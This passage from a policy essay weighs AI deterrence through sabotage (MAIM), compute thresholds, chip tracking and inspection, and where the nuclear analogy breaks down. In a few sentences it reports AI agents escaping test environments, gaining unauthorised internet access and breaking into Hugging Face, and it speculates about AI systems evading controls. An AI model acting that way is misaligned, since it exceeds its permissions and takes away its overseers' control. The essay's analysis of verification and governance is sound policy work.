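Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say it therefore doesn't need some of the conditions that MAD needs. For example, a saboteur can stay anonymous, because a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. This is a fair answer, but the Iranian comparison also weakens their case, because Iran kept enriching uranium while under threat of attack for almost two decades.

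### Would the leader dominate?

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that one country would get far enough ahead. In early 2025 they put China about six months behind the United States and thought it could probably steal an American model. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a country with superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one side gained control.

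Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a short lead into a huge one. They quote Sam Altman's speculation about doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the earlier pace. This answers the point about the size of the lead, but not Fearon's, because a country five years behind in AI could still have submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

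Deterrence depends as much on what governments believe as on what is true. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a later review of the debate, Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr sees no sign that either the US or Chinese government expects a sudden strategic defeat.

Some people in Washington take the possibility seriously. Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, published in August, raised the idea of striking Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching human-level AI first, according to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Stokes also said that American agencies should work out what intelligence would justify such action, according to a South China Morning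 Post report quoted by ludditus in *Look who wants to start another war!*.

### Would a rival see the red line?

When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe the evidence. The Modern War Institute at West Point cites this case to argue that nobody is likely to have a comparable way to detect superintelligence.

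Satellites can count data centres but cannot detect new algorithms. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because it had needed far less money and equipment than they expected. He also warns that a country fearing sabotage has good reason to spread false information to make its progress look slower.

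Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as a red line. David Abecassis examines that choice in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. He lists seven conditions for successful deterrence:

- A state cannot reach the forbidden goal without crossing the red line.
- Others can detect when it does.
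- Everyone understands where the line is.
- The state making the threat is able to carry it out.
- It is also willing to.
- The punishment outweighs the gain.
- The threatened government responds to costs and benefits.

Abecassis finds MAIM weak on the first three. Developers already use AI in their research, and its share of the work can grow gradually, with no obvious moment for a rival to object. Developers can also make a model more capable after the main training run. They can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign spy would know less than they do.

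Rivals would also have little warning before a developer automated AI research. A developer whose models write software well might be as close to that step as Iran's 60 percent uranium was to weapons grade, since it could assign the same models, on the same chips, to AI research.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, and that a red line need not be exact. The United States has never said exactly how bad a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to bring a military response, and nobody has tested the threshold. But a government notices when its power grid fails and only has to decide how to respond, while under MAIM it might not know that a rival had crossed the red line.

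### How easy is sabotage?

MIRI thinks sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it. Even Stuxnet broke only about a tenth of the centrifuges at Natanz. Developers can restore their work from saved copies, and an attack on chips at several sites would probably be discovered before it reached them all. In exercises Abecassis has taken part in, people playing the American and Chinese governments often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but he had not yet seen them halt development.

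Physical attacks could do more damage. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its war with the United States, but neither host country has nuclear weapons. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney adds that China apparently cannot launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would know was non-nuclear.

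MAIM depends on the present concentration of chips, which may not last. Developers could spread a training run over several smaller sites or build fortified ones. A reader of Delaney's review calculated that if the cost of training an equally capable model kept falling by two-thirds a year, a run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could hide a project of that size fairly easily. The most advanced models would still need large sites, but less advanced ones could also cross a fixed red line.

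Stronger computer security would create a different problem. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if frontier projects became very hard to sabotage by stealth or hacking, rivals could threaten them only with missiles. The mild responses at the bottom of the escalation ladder would no longer work, and a government might have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

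Copies of the model weights could also survive any attack on the data centre. But stealing the weights could help keep the peace, because a country that had stolen its rival's model would be less far behind and have less reason to attack.

### Would the threat stop anyone from racing?

Iskander Rehman, Mazarr and another RAND colleague object that a government loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try. Suppose that success is worth 100 to a government, that sabotage works 80 percent of the time, and that a failed attempt wastes 5. The expected value of trying is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 5, or 16. To deter this government, the loss from failure would have to exceed 25. Sabotaging the project would not cause that large a loss, so the rival would have to threaten something else as well. MIRI calls this a shift from denial to punishment and considers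 it much more dangerous. A smaller loss might still deter a cautious government.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a government determined to race. That government would have to spend time and money protecting its project, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming research methods.

The threatened state could also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States left open the possibility of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's "ostensibly harmless activity". They add that this could change if a government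 had clear evidence of runaway progress, since the United States was willing to risk nuclear war over missiles in Cuba.

Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step toward it is fairly likely.

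### A red line three months away

Suppose China has told the United States that it will not tolerate fully automated AI research. Its intelligence agencies now report that an American company's training run will produce a model capable of it in about three months. Several groups of people would need to know different things:

- The intelligence agencies would need to know where the run is taking place, when it will end and where the company keeps its saved copies.
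- AI specialists would have to judge what the finished model will be able to do, which the company itself may not know.
- Military planners would need to know how long each kind of sabotage would delay the run, and how Washington would interpret it.
- The American government would need to know that the company was close to China's red line and what would satisfy Beijing.

Washington might honestly deny that anything was wrong, since even OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

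Suppose that "about three months" means any time between one month and five, all equally likely. If China spends two months gathering evidence and talking to Washington, there is a 25 percent chance that the model already exists. If it waits three months, the chance is 50 percent. To be certain of acting in time, it would have to act within the first month, when it has the least evidence.

China's leaders would also have to decide how sure they must be that the run will cross the line at all. Let q be the probability that it will, s the probability that an attack would stop it, D the harm of being dominated and W the harm an attack would bring through retaliation. Attacking looks better than waiting if

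q × s × D > W

If the leaders think domination would be five times as bad as the retaliation, and are certain the attack would work, they would attack whenever they were more than 20 percent confident that the project would cross the line. At just over 20 percent, there would be an almost 80 percent chance that the project they attacked was never going to cross it. If the attack had an even chance of working, they would need 40 percent confidence. Doubts about whether sabotage would work therefore make a mistaken attack less likely, but they also make the threat less believable.

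If the training run finishes earlier than expected, the company can copy the model, and China would have to find every copy while automated research was already under way. If China sabotages a run that turns out to be harmless, it will have attacked an ordinary business. The United States would probably retaliate, and it would try to work out how China had been watching the company and hide the next run better.

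The ladder of responses is meant to reduce these dangers. Slight interference in the first month would do little harm if the estimate was wrong, and would give China time to improve it. But if China kept the interference secret, the company might blame faulty equipment and carry on. To send a warning, China would have to let Washington know that the sabotage was deliberate, which would make retaliation more likely.

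### Inspection or hiding

An inspector could settle many of the questions in this example. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that governments won't hurry to accept inspection without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage gives them one. The American company would be safer if it could prove that its run would stop short of the line. Delaney also thinks both countries would benefit from reliable checks, because without them each would be tempted to break out in secret before the other. But the countries would have to design the checks beforehand, since three months is too short to negotiate and test them.

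MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat is meant to gain a state access to a rival's AI work but isn't credible unless the state can already see that work. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which outsiders can observe. This would delay many useful kinds of AI.

Another way out of the circle is to agree on limits first and use the threat of sabotage to enforce them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, proposed this in 2023, writing that countries in such an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Everyone would then know what the limit was, but governments would have to agree on it without first using sabotage to force each other to negotiate.

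The threat could also drive projects into hiding. Mazarr recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI, and that they conceal, disperse and fortify their own systems so that no attack would be worthwhile. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient. Each country might then worry less about being attacked, but it would know less about what the other was doing.

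Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fortification as a warning sign if a state also refused to negotiate or be open about its work. But a country that only wanted to keep its model weights from criminals would need much of the same protection. The strategy that includes MAIM also aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, which would be harder if data centres were left open to foreign sabotage.

Governments would have more reason to accept inspections, rather than hide their data centres, if inspections protected the sites from attack. Rival governments could promise not to strike any data centre that admitted inspectors and stayed within agreed limits. But Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025, when inspectors were visiting them almost daily, and that would give any government reason to doubt such a promise.

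## Checking limits on AI through chips and data centres

Governments that preferred inspections to sabotage would have to agree on what to inspect. Daley examines one possible agreement, under which the United States and China must each declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of compute, and let the other monitor it. Large runs would stay legal, because the aim is only to warn each government of what the other is building.

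National laws would require AI companies, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal tampering. A joint technical secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips and other evidence, and could ask for access to a site if it found a discrepancy. It would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are, what they have computed, and whether either country has undeclared sites.

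Daley assumes that both governments want this kind of warning. A government that expected a small lead to turn into lasting dominance would have good reason to refuse, because the warning would help its rival catch up.

### Setting the threshold

Specialists measure the compute in a training run by counting arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four would ban training runs above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. Daley does not specify a limit.

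The threshold determines how large a secret site would have to be. An H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, can in theory do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If a real run achieves 40 percent of that, it would take this long to reach each threshold:

| Threshold (operations) | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
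| 10^25 | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A low threshold covers more models, but even a small site can then break the rule. Monitors would also have to work quickly, because a cluster of 100,000 chips passes 10^25 operations in three days. A monthly visit would come too late. Daley notes that if monitors find a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the information comes too late to serve as a warning.

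### Chips compared with uranium

Chips are easier to track than nuclear material in some ways and harder in others:

| | Uranium and plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Many countries have uranium, but few can enrich it or extract plutonium | One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all the most advanced chips |
| Counting | Inspectors can count fuel assemblies but must measure powders and liquids | Every chip is a separate object with its own identity |
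| Cost | Enrichment and reprocessing plants cost billions of dollars | A chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a cluster of 10,000 costs hundreds of millions |
| Physical traces | Both materials emit radiation, and processing them leaves particles behind | Chips emit no radiation, and a banned run leaves no mark on them |
| Useful life | Thousands of years or more | A few years before newer chips far outperform them |
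| Result of cheating | A limited number of bombs, each of which needs more material | A file that anyone who holds it can copy |

Concentrated supply is the strongest argument for controlling chips. Along with TSMC, the supply depends on the only three companies that make the high-speed memory AI chips need, and on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could follow every new chip from the factory to the data centre and, as a last resort, stop production. They consider a secret factory for frontier chips unworkable today.

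The most serious weakness of checking AI limits through chips is the lack of physical traces. Inspectors at Yongbyon could date North Korea's plutonium work from particles on the equipment, but nobody can examine a chip and tell what it computed last year. Inspectors would have to rely on records made when the computation took place.

Chips become outdated quickly, which somewhat limits the value of a hidden stock. But better training methods let old chips produce more capable models, which partly offsets this. Because model weights can be copied, missing a single training run could matter more than missing enough uranium for one bomb.

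Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors used physical measurements that any trained expert could confirm. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could use a neutron detector to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable test for whether an AI system will cause harm. Daley's agreement avoids part of this problem because monitors would have to establish only the size of a training run, not whether the model was dangerous.

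The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, objects to applying the counting methods of arms control to AI because it sees AI as a general-purpose technology for which countries compete by building up chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to a cap, since a country that accepted one would give up economic as well as military benefits. It is weaker against a duty to declare large training runs, which would leave both countries free to compete.

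### American export controls and smuggling

The United States already restricts the supply of AI chips without China's agreement. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has controlled exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The controls resemble the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, except that a single government writes them and China, the main target, never promised to forgo the restricted goods.

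In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how hard these rules are to enforce. Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and distributors, who supply many small resellers around the world. Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable for what a reseller does unless they knew it planned to divert the chips. BIS also has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS in the 2027 budget year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would only partly make up the shortfall.

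In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men fooled inspectors with dummy servers bearing copied labels and serial numbers, after the real ones had gone to China. Chip inspectors would have to watch for dummies, as the IAEA's nuclear inspectors do.

Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment works and that its labels show no signs of tampering. A stronger test uses a secret key stored inside each advanced chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, and only the real chip can return it with the correct digital signature.

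Inspectors could also ask the owner to send in particular chips, chosen at random, within 24 to 48 hours. For export controls, the owner would send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate, and the short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. These requests need not disrupt the owner's work much, since technicians at one American supercomputing centre already replaced about 0.45 percent of such chips each year because of faults.

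These methods could later serve an agreement with China, but smuggling would complicate the first declaration. A complete Chinese list would include chips imported in breach of American law. Beijing might leave them out to protect the people who supplied them, which would make the declaration false. Washington might have to promise not to use the list to prosecute anyone or cut off supplies.

### Locating a chip by the speed of light

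A chip's location can also be checked remotely by timing its reply to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so if t is the time between the question and the signed answer, and c is the speed of light, the chip's distance d from the server must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2

A reply after two thousandths of a second means the chip is within 300 kilometres of the trusted server. Signals travel through cables and equipment more slowly than light travels in a vacuum, so the chip is probably much closer. Estimates based on normal internet delays are less secure than this physical limit, because a smuggler with an unusually fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is. Someone who took over the trusted server could also falsify the times.

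Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, and that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million. Nvidia is developing a version of the method. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

Export controls often require knowing only which country a chip is in. The secretariat in Daley's case would want to know which building, so it would need a server close to every declared site. China would probably not trust servers run by Nvidia, and chips designed by Chinese companies would need a similar feature. The method also fails while chips are in transit or switched off.

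### What 300 inspections can show

Inspectors would not have to examine every declared chip. Suppose a country misuses 1 percent of them and inspectors choose 300 at random. Each choice has a 99 percent chance of missing the misused chips, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

For large stocks, this result hardly depends on the total number of chips. Three hundred inspections give almost the same assurance of detecting misuse of 1 percent of the chips whether the country has 100,000 or five million.

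But 1 percent of five million chips is 50,000, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about six days. If a violator misused only 10,000 chips, or 0.2 percent, 300 inspections would have only a 45 percent chance of finding one of them. It would take about 1,500 inspections to bring the chance back to 95 percent.

The calculation also assumes that inspecting a misused chip always reveals the misuse. If inspection reveals it only half the time, and 1 percent of chips are misused, the chance that 300 inspections catch any misuse falls from 95 to 78 percent. Even a 50 percent detection rate would require reliable records of what each chip had been doing, because chips carry no trace of past work.

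Random inspection of declared chips cannot detect chips that a country left off its declaration. If a country declares a million chips, uses them all legally and hides another 50,000, inspectors could examine every declared chip and find no violation, as happened with Iraq's declared nuclear material.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how many chips could be hidden, using counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further work would probably trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. One percent of those could complete a training run of 10^25 operations in a month.

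Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch had located buildings that held about three million chips, only 15 percent of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with spies and better satellites could find more.

Satellites can usually find a data centre that draws 10 megawatts or more, which is roughly what 10,000 H100s need. Its water-cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In one test, software for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. The sample was small, but smaller sites are also physically harder to tell apart from ordinary buildings. The cooling units for 1,000 chips resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a shipping container.

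A high threshold would therefore be much easier to enforce. At 10^27 operations, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to break the rule, so monitors would not need to catch every site that size. At 10^24, they would have to find sites with 1,000 chips, which could break the rule in a month. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that these estimates assume nobody is trying to hide. They could not rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a government tried seriously to conceal one.

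### Baker's comparison and the readiness of the hardware

Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI because the strongest nuclear verification systems, unlike earlier ones, had no known major failures. They detected every known attempt at serious cheating, but only a few such attempts tested them.

Baker's 2023 study examines the main obstacles to checking large-scale AI training and whether states overcame similar ones in nuclear arms control. AI companies may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all countries disclose the locations of their nuclear energy plants, and the superpowers shared the locations of missile bases. By Baker's rough estimate, the direct costs of inspection would be similar to or lower than those of nuclear safeguards. The lack of any precedent for AI inspections would matter less if governments began with a limited system, as they did with nuclear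 safeguards, which at first covered only some reactors.

Baker concludes that the foreseeable difficulties could become no harder than those nuclear negotiators managed, but only after substantial preparation. Engineers would need secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing what runs on them. Governments would need to set up an inspection system early, even if it is incomplete, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly when they had the political will.

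Ansari's April 2026 review suggests that much of this preparation remains undone. It rates 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use. Inspectors can already visit sites, and power meters and cloud companies' billing records can show heavy computing. Registers of chips and location checks by software should be possible fairly soon. The methods a treaty would need most, including hardware switches that can disable a chip and meters inside chips that count operations, are still at the research stage.

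Researchers have not yet made proof of training secure and cheap enough for a frontier model. In this method, the chips would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and record a short digital fingerprint of each. Inspectors could later choose two neighbouring copies, repeat the training between them on a computer that both sides trusted, and check that the result matched the later copy's fingerprint. This would make it hard for a developer to pass off one training run as another.

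Ansari expects the most important methods of checking limits on AI to take six to eight years or more, including about four years for new chips to replace enough of the old ones. Governments could insist on the necessary features in new chips while chip manufacturing remains concentrated, but that concentration may weaken between about 2032 and 2036. If work began in 2027, the methods would be ready in about 2033 to 2035 at the earliest, which leaves little room for delay. These dates are one researcher's judgment. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, thinks a scalable verification system may take "a few years of intense effort".

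Chips may not need to be perfectly secure. A government with specialised laboratories could open and alter a few chips, but hardly thousands. Ansari therefore recommends aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. A hidden weakness added during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip of that type.

Counting chips could also help inspectors verify an early agreement. Even at their theoretical peak, 3,800 H100s could not reach 10^25 operations in 30 days, so inspectors could clear a site for the month if they confirmed that it had no more than that number. For larger sites, they would have to ask for records of what the chips had done, and they currently have no reliable way to prove that those records are true.

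### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Better monitoring tools might not make an agreement easier to reach. Daley starts from Coe and Vaynman's argument that the access needed to check compliance can also expose a country's weaknesses. The same cluster may train a commercial model one week and serve the armed forces the next, so inspectors measuring a training run could learn how quickly a country can bring its chips together, where its network is slow, and which sites do military work.

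Better analysis adds to this danger. Even brief reports that a site is complying could, over several months, reveal how often a company starts new experiments or how reliable its chips are. An intelligence agency could combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and records of power use. It could also keep the data and study it years later with more capable AI, so a government would have to consider what future systems might extract from the data it shares.

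Daley also argues that scientists cannot settle how much verification is enough. They can estimate the chance of missing a secret training run, but politicians decide whether to accept that chance, as they did when Moscow offered three inspections and Washington wanted seven. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way of cheating and demand more checks.

These pressures can reinforce each other. A government worried about spying restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain. Critics on that side then demand more access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. This may explain why a technically better monitor could reduce the chance of a deal.

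A more hopeful article in Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, argues that modern cryptography lets one party run an agreed calculation on its private data and prove that the answer is correct without showing the data. A Chinese company could in principle prove that a run had stayed below the threshold while revealing nothing else about it. This could remove much of the risk in each check.

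Cryptography would not stop an intelligence agency from combining many harmless answers with other evidence. It also could not show that a company had included all its chips in the calculation. Daley proposes that engineers test how much each method reveals over repeated use, and that the inspected country be allowed to see what monitors have collected and kept. He says this could slow the cycle but does not claim it would end it. The nuclear test measurements of 1988 give some reason for hope, because engineers found ways to measure what they needed to while protecting the design of the bomb.

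### Technical work before a political opening

Those measurements were possible partly because scientists had studied the problem for years before their governments were ready to act. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban.

*Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), advises AI specialists to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opportunity seems unlikely. Both men come from the nuclear field, and they judge that its main obstacles were political. If that is also true of AI, finished technology will not produce an agreement by itself. But political openings can be short, as the one in 1946 was, and governments could miss the next one if their engineers still needed six years to finish the technology.

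Panda and McKeon also warn people who write about AI against treating all nuclear verification as the same. The IAEA checks whether a country's civilian nuclear work stays civilian, while arms control inspectors check whether a rival is complying with an agreement. Daley's case would need elements of both, because each government would have to make its own companies report truthfully and then convince the other government that it had done so.

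Some of the work could start without a treaty. American and Chinese scientists could test the same methods separately, compare how much cheating each method caught, and publish any results that would not help cheats. Daley wants short cycles of testing instead of another twenty-year effort, because the models and chips will keep changing.

### What a compute threshold misses

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts regularly give new models a broad set of tests to keep a compute threshold up to date as training methods improve. The experts would lower the threshold when a model matched an earlier one with less compute. But a lower threshold would cover smaller sites, which satellites cannot find, so better algorithms would make the agreement harder to enforce even if nobody cheated.

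Developers may also spread a training run over several places. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents, over ordinary internet connections. These models are much smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up as frontier models grow. A developer could also split a run among cloud providers so that each one sees only a small job. In one theoretical example, a run of 5.8 × 10^23 operations becomes 58 jobs of 10^22. The secretariat would have to combine reports from different companies and countries to notice that the jobs belonged together.

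The rule would also need to define a single training run. Otherwise, a developer could stop just below the threshold, save the weights and call the next stage a new project. Counting all the compute that went into a set of weights would close that gap, but monitors would then need a reliable history of every large model.

Some gains in capability take very little training. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically uses less than 1 percent of the original compute. A developer can also use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. The large model's training run would have been declared, but the smaller model could have many of the same abilities and never be declared.

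A limit on training also misses what a developer gains by running a model for longer or in more copies. Daley therefore treats training compute as a useful warning sign for now and expects what is monitored to change. Governments could extend the duty to declare so that it covers large amounts of compute used to run models, but a popular chatbot might pass any such threshold in an ordinary week. Monitors would then have to distinguish millions of customers' requests from a large research project running on the same chips, which would mean looking much more closely at what the company and its customers were doing.

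## How far the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI holds

Nearly every proposal for international limits on AI uses the history of nuclear weapons as a guide, and so do some proposals for a race to develop it. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, has since called the competition "Manhattan Project 2", according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. People use the same history to support opposite policies, so it matters which parts of it apply to AI.

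### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Hatz sorted the 43 works in her review by the problem each one addressed:

- how scientists and governments first respond to a technology that could transform the world
- how rival states can compete without starting a war
- which international institutions and agreements might work
- how a country should regulate AI safety at home

Research on domestic AI regulation draws more on nuclear power than on nuclear weapons. Some researchers want AI developers to show in advance that the risks from their systems stay below a set level, as nuclear plant operators must. Others look to nuclear liability law, which often makes the operator responsible for an accident and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

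Hatz argues that researchers can learn from nuclear history without copying its institutions, because it also supplies concepts, warnings and bolder options. Hatz is answering critics, who often reject the comparison because the two technologies are so different. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined theories of nuclear arms races and patent races. They found that spending on safety can increase the danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner. The philosopher Toby Ord takes a warning from the Manhattan Project, whose secrets reached Soviet spies despite tight security. He concludes that AI developers should not put off safety work in the belief that rivals are far behind. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan was once serious policy, so people can propose international ownership of AI without sounding absurd.

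The warnings drawn from nuclear history depend more on AI being similar to nuclear weapons than Hatz allows. Ord's lesson, for example, holds only if AI secrets leak about as easily as nuclear secrets did. Bold proposals need less support from history, because they only have to be worth discussing.

### Many uses, and no sharp line

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) first object that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. This weakens the case for broad caps and bans, because a country that accepted one would give up far more than a weapon. It is less of a problem for narrow agreements, which could limit one use of AI, such as its role in launching nuclear weapons, or restrict only the largest training runs. The Chemical Weapons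 Convention similarly bans chemical weapons while allowing the chemical industry to operate.

The same AI Frontiers essay argues that even an old, crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Non-proliferation focuses on stopping countries from getting a first bomb, and AI has no obvious equivalent. But if AI's value rises gradually, verification would not have to catch every small violation, because a training run slightly over a limit might give the violator only a small advantage. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could create a similar threshold if it gave its first owner a lasting lead, though they consider the idea unproven.

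### Private companies in the lead

More than 60 specialists in AI and nuclear policy discussed the comparison in Washington in February 2026 and found it "informative and incomplete", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). One difference they stressed was that governments built the bomb and still control it, while private companies build most advanced AI. Investment in AI data centres has passed $400 billion, compared with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

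The lesson of 1991, when President Bush could order his forces to give up thousands of weapons, applies less well to AI because companies develop it. A president who wanted to slow AI development would need legal powers over those companies or their cooperation. The War on the Rocks article adds that the head of one company can decide to release a powerful model to the public, and that nuclear weapons have no equivalent.

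Governments regulate private reactors and chemical plants, so private ownership doesn't rule out an international agreement. But it does affect whether domestic or international rules should come first. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. A government that can't make its own developers report a training run has little to offer another government in a negotiation. But waiting for complete national laws would cause delays, and governments can start talks while legislatures work.

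### Copying and speed

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trailed the best models by about four months. This greatly weakens the lesson of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members could slow the spread of nuclear weapons for decades by refusing to sell equipment. An AI agreement that kept a dangerous model inside a few companies but did not restrict open releases might keep that level of capability from everyone else for only about four months. That could be long enough to fix software flaws the model had found, but not to build lasting defences.

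Horowitz and Kahn also doubt that chips can serve the same role in controlling AI that uranium serves in controlling nuclear weapons, because smugglers already get chips into China and chip-making may not stay concentrated. They add that if a freely available model is good enough for most military and criminal purposes, controlling the most advanced models won't prevent those uses. Supporters of chip controls answer that the most dangerous new abilities are likely to appear first in the largest models, which still need huge data centres. Both claims can be true, in which case chip controls could delay a new danger without containing it afterwards.

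Fast progress in AI weakens the lesson that institutions can start small and improve after they fail, because the IAEA needed decades to do so. Participants in the Washington meeting doubted that anyone could recreate the whole non-proliferation system for AI, and suggested many small steps instead, such as shared test methods and voluntary commitments. Small steps suit a fast-changing technology because governments can revise them easily, but they leave companies free to do whatever the rules don't yet cover.

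In a paper for the meeting, Panda warned against assuming that AI's effects will come as fast as advances in the technology. AI may spread through armies and economies gradually, as electricity and aviation did, which would give governments longer to adapt than the pace of new models suggests.

### No Hiroshima

Panda and Christopher David LaRoche made a broader case against the comparison in a 2026 essay for Foreign Affairs, which the news site Minval Politika published in Russian. They note that AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have reported that their models left test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. These incidents alarmed Washington, but they were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale harm. Panda and LaRoche doubt that such incidents can create lasting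 pressure for oversight.

AI has had no disaster comparable to Hiroshima, so there is less reason to hope that a shock will make radical proposals respectable, as one did in 1946. But Hiroshima did not lead to an agreement. The main motive for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty two decades later was the growing number of nuclear states, which officials could observe without a new catastrophe. A steady increase in damaging AI incidents might similarly motivate an agreement.

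### A weapon that may not obey

Unlike a warhead, an AI system can form plans and may act against its makers' wishes, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. This weakens the lessons that depend on governments controlling what they promise to limit, because a state could break an agreement without intending to. Deterrence also depends on the target fearing punishment, and nobody knows whether an AI system that had escaped control would fear it.

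The risk of losing control of an AI system has a partial parallel in unauthorised nuclear launch, which the coded locks of the 1960s were meant to prevent. Those locks worked because a weapon can't learn to get around them, whereas an AI system might. The danger of losing control also gives rivals a common interest that they mostly lacked in the nuclear case, because an uncontrollable AI system would threaten the country that built it too. An American bomb threatened only America's enemies, unless there was an accident or a war.

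### Could both sides gain from a deal?

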